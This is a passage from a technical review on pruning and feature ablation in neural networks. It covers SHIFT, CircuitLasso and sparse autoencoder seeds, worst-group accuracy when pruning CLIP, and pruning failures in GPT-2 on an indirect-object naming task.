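where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy, A_abl is its accuracy after the features are gone, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained on unbiased data. If these are 60%, 80% and 95%, the score is 20/35, or 0.57. Researchers still use this test. *Aligned Training* (2026), for instance, reports higher scores than a standard autoencoder at every level of sparsity on a small language model, Pythia 160M.

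CircuitLasso, a more recent alternative to SHIFT, learns a sparse network of links between features. According to *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), it needs fewer features than SHIFT on Bias in Bios and much less computing time, especially on large models.

Other recent results suggest that single features are less reliable targets for pruning than this approach requires. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected features, one at a time, in an aircraft classifier. The predicted classes never changed, because the evidence was spread over many features and image positions. If a spurious cue is spread out in the same way, removing the most obvious feature will leave most of the cue in place.

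Retraining the autoencoder can also change its features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of an image model from different random starting points and matched their features by direction. Removing a feature had nearly the same effect on the model's output as removing its match for only 12% to 70% of matched feature pairs, depending on the model, layer and number of features. Two teams following the same procedure could therefore both remove a "background" feature and get different classifiers. Measuring how each removal affects the output is safer than relying on a feature's description.

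### When compression hurts the worst group

All these methods are meant to remove something harmful, whereas most pruning in practice is only meant to make a model smaller. Pruning for size can increase reliance on a spurious cue without much effect on average accuracy. In 2020, Hooker and colleagues reported that pruned networks trained on face images lost far more accuracy on rare groups than on average. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh found in 2023 that networks could lose 90% of their weights without becoming much more biased, but that bias grew when more were removed.

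A newer study of CLIP, *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (Zawish and Davy, 2026), shows how much the result depends on the rule for choosing what to remove. It speeds up CLIP by discarding half of the 256 patches in each image. This removes parts of the input and leaves the network's weights and heads intact, so the results are only indirect evidence about pruning components. The table compares worst-group accuracy for three ways of choosing which patches to keep. FastV keeps the patches that receive the most attention inside the model. Text-guided pruning keeps those most similar to a text such as "a photo of a bird". MARS, Zawish and Davy's method, blanks out the background and then keeps mostly patches of the object.

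| Dataset | Location of the cue | Full CLIP | FastV | Text-guided | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 50.8 | 59.3 | 18.5 | 67.3 |
| UrbanCars | Background | 22.8 | 26.2 | 20.0 | 40.3 |
| CelebA | Face | 79.6 | 75.6 | 74.0 | 64.7 |

Text-guided pruning does so badly on Waterbirds because CLIP rates background patches as more similar to the word "bird" than patches showing the bird. The rule therefore keeps the background and discards the bird. Zawish and Davy suggest this happens because birds vary a lot in appearance, while the scenery around them is more uniform and repeatedly appears with the same captions. Both standard pruning rules failed in the same way in the two-feature example, where they kept colour and removed shape.

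Ordinary compression isn't always harmful, however, and targeted pruning helps only if the targeted feature is spurious. Over eight datasets, five standard methods changed worst-group accuracy by between −7% and +2% on average, relative to the full model. MARS, which deliberately targets backgrounds, caused an average loss of 32%. On ImageNet-9, it reduced worst-group accuracy from 87.5% to 26.3%.

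Zawish and Davy propose checking this in advance by subtracting the average text similarity of object patches from that of background patches. If the difference is positive, the background is misleading CLIP and masking should help. The sign was right for seven of eight datasets, though for one of the seven, worst-group accuracy was zero with or without masking. It was wrong for MetaShifts, which has 11 kinds of background. Following the rule there meant using MARS, with a worst-group accuracy of 52.2%, instead of FastV, with 87.8%. Because of this error, always using FastV would have given a slightly better average over the eight datasets than following the rule, 51.1% against 49.4%.

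The amount of pruning also matters, but pruning more isn't always worse. For Llama on BoolQ, Ali and colleagues found almost the same gain at every rate from 10% to 35%, and a smaller one at 40%. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, found a stranger pattern in GPT-2, a small and well-studied language model. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. The correct answer is "Mary", and the unpruned model gives it a higher probability than "John" in 94.8% of these sentences.

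When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30% of the neurons according to the size of their weights, accuracy fell to 17.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. They hadn't touched any of the 26 attention heads known to perform this task, but one of the most important heads gave 65% of its attention to "John" and 5% to "Mary", because the missing neurons had supplied the information it needed to find the right name. Removing 70% of the neurons left so little information that the model was close to guessing, with 42.2% accuracy. Faumi and Sumanathilaka don't test a spurious cue, and they contradict themselves about whether they removed the smallest neurons or the largest. But the 30% result shows that pruning can make a model do worse than guessing by removing neurons that intact attention heads rely on.

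Perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a language model predicts text, was a misleading guide to this damage. Removing 30% of the neurons raised it from 11.5 to 74.6, and removing 30% of the attention heads at random raised it to 140.1, yet the model with fewer heads chose the right name twice as often. For a model with a known spurious cue, accuracy on bias-conflicting examples would be a more direct check. An engineer could also look for changes in particular internal features, since Gupte and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on a full model describe its pruned version only slightly less well.
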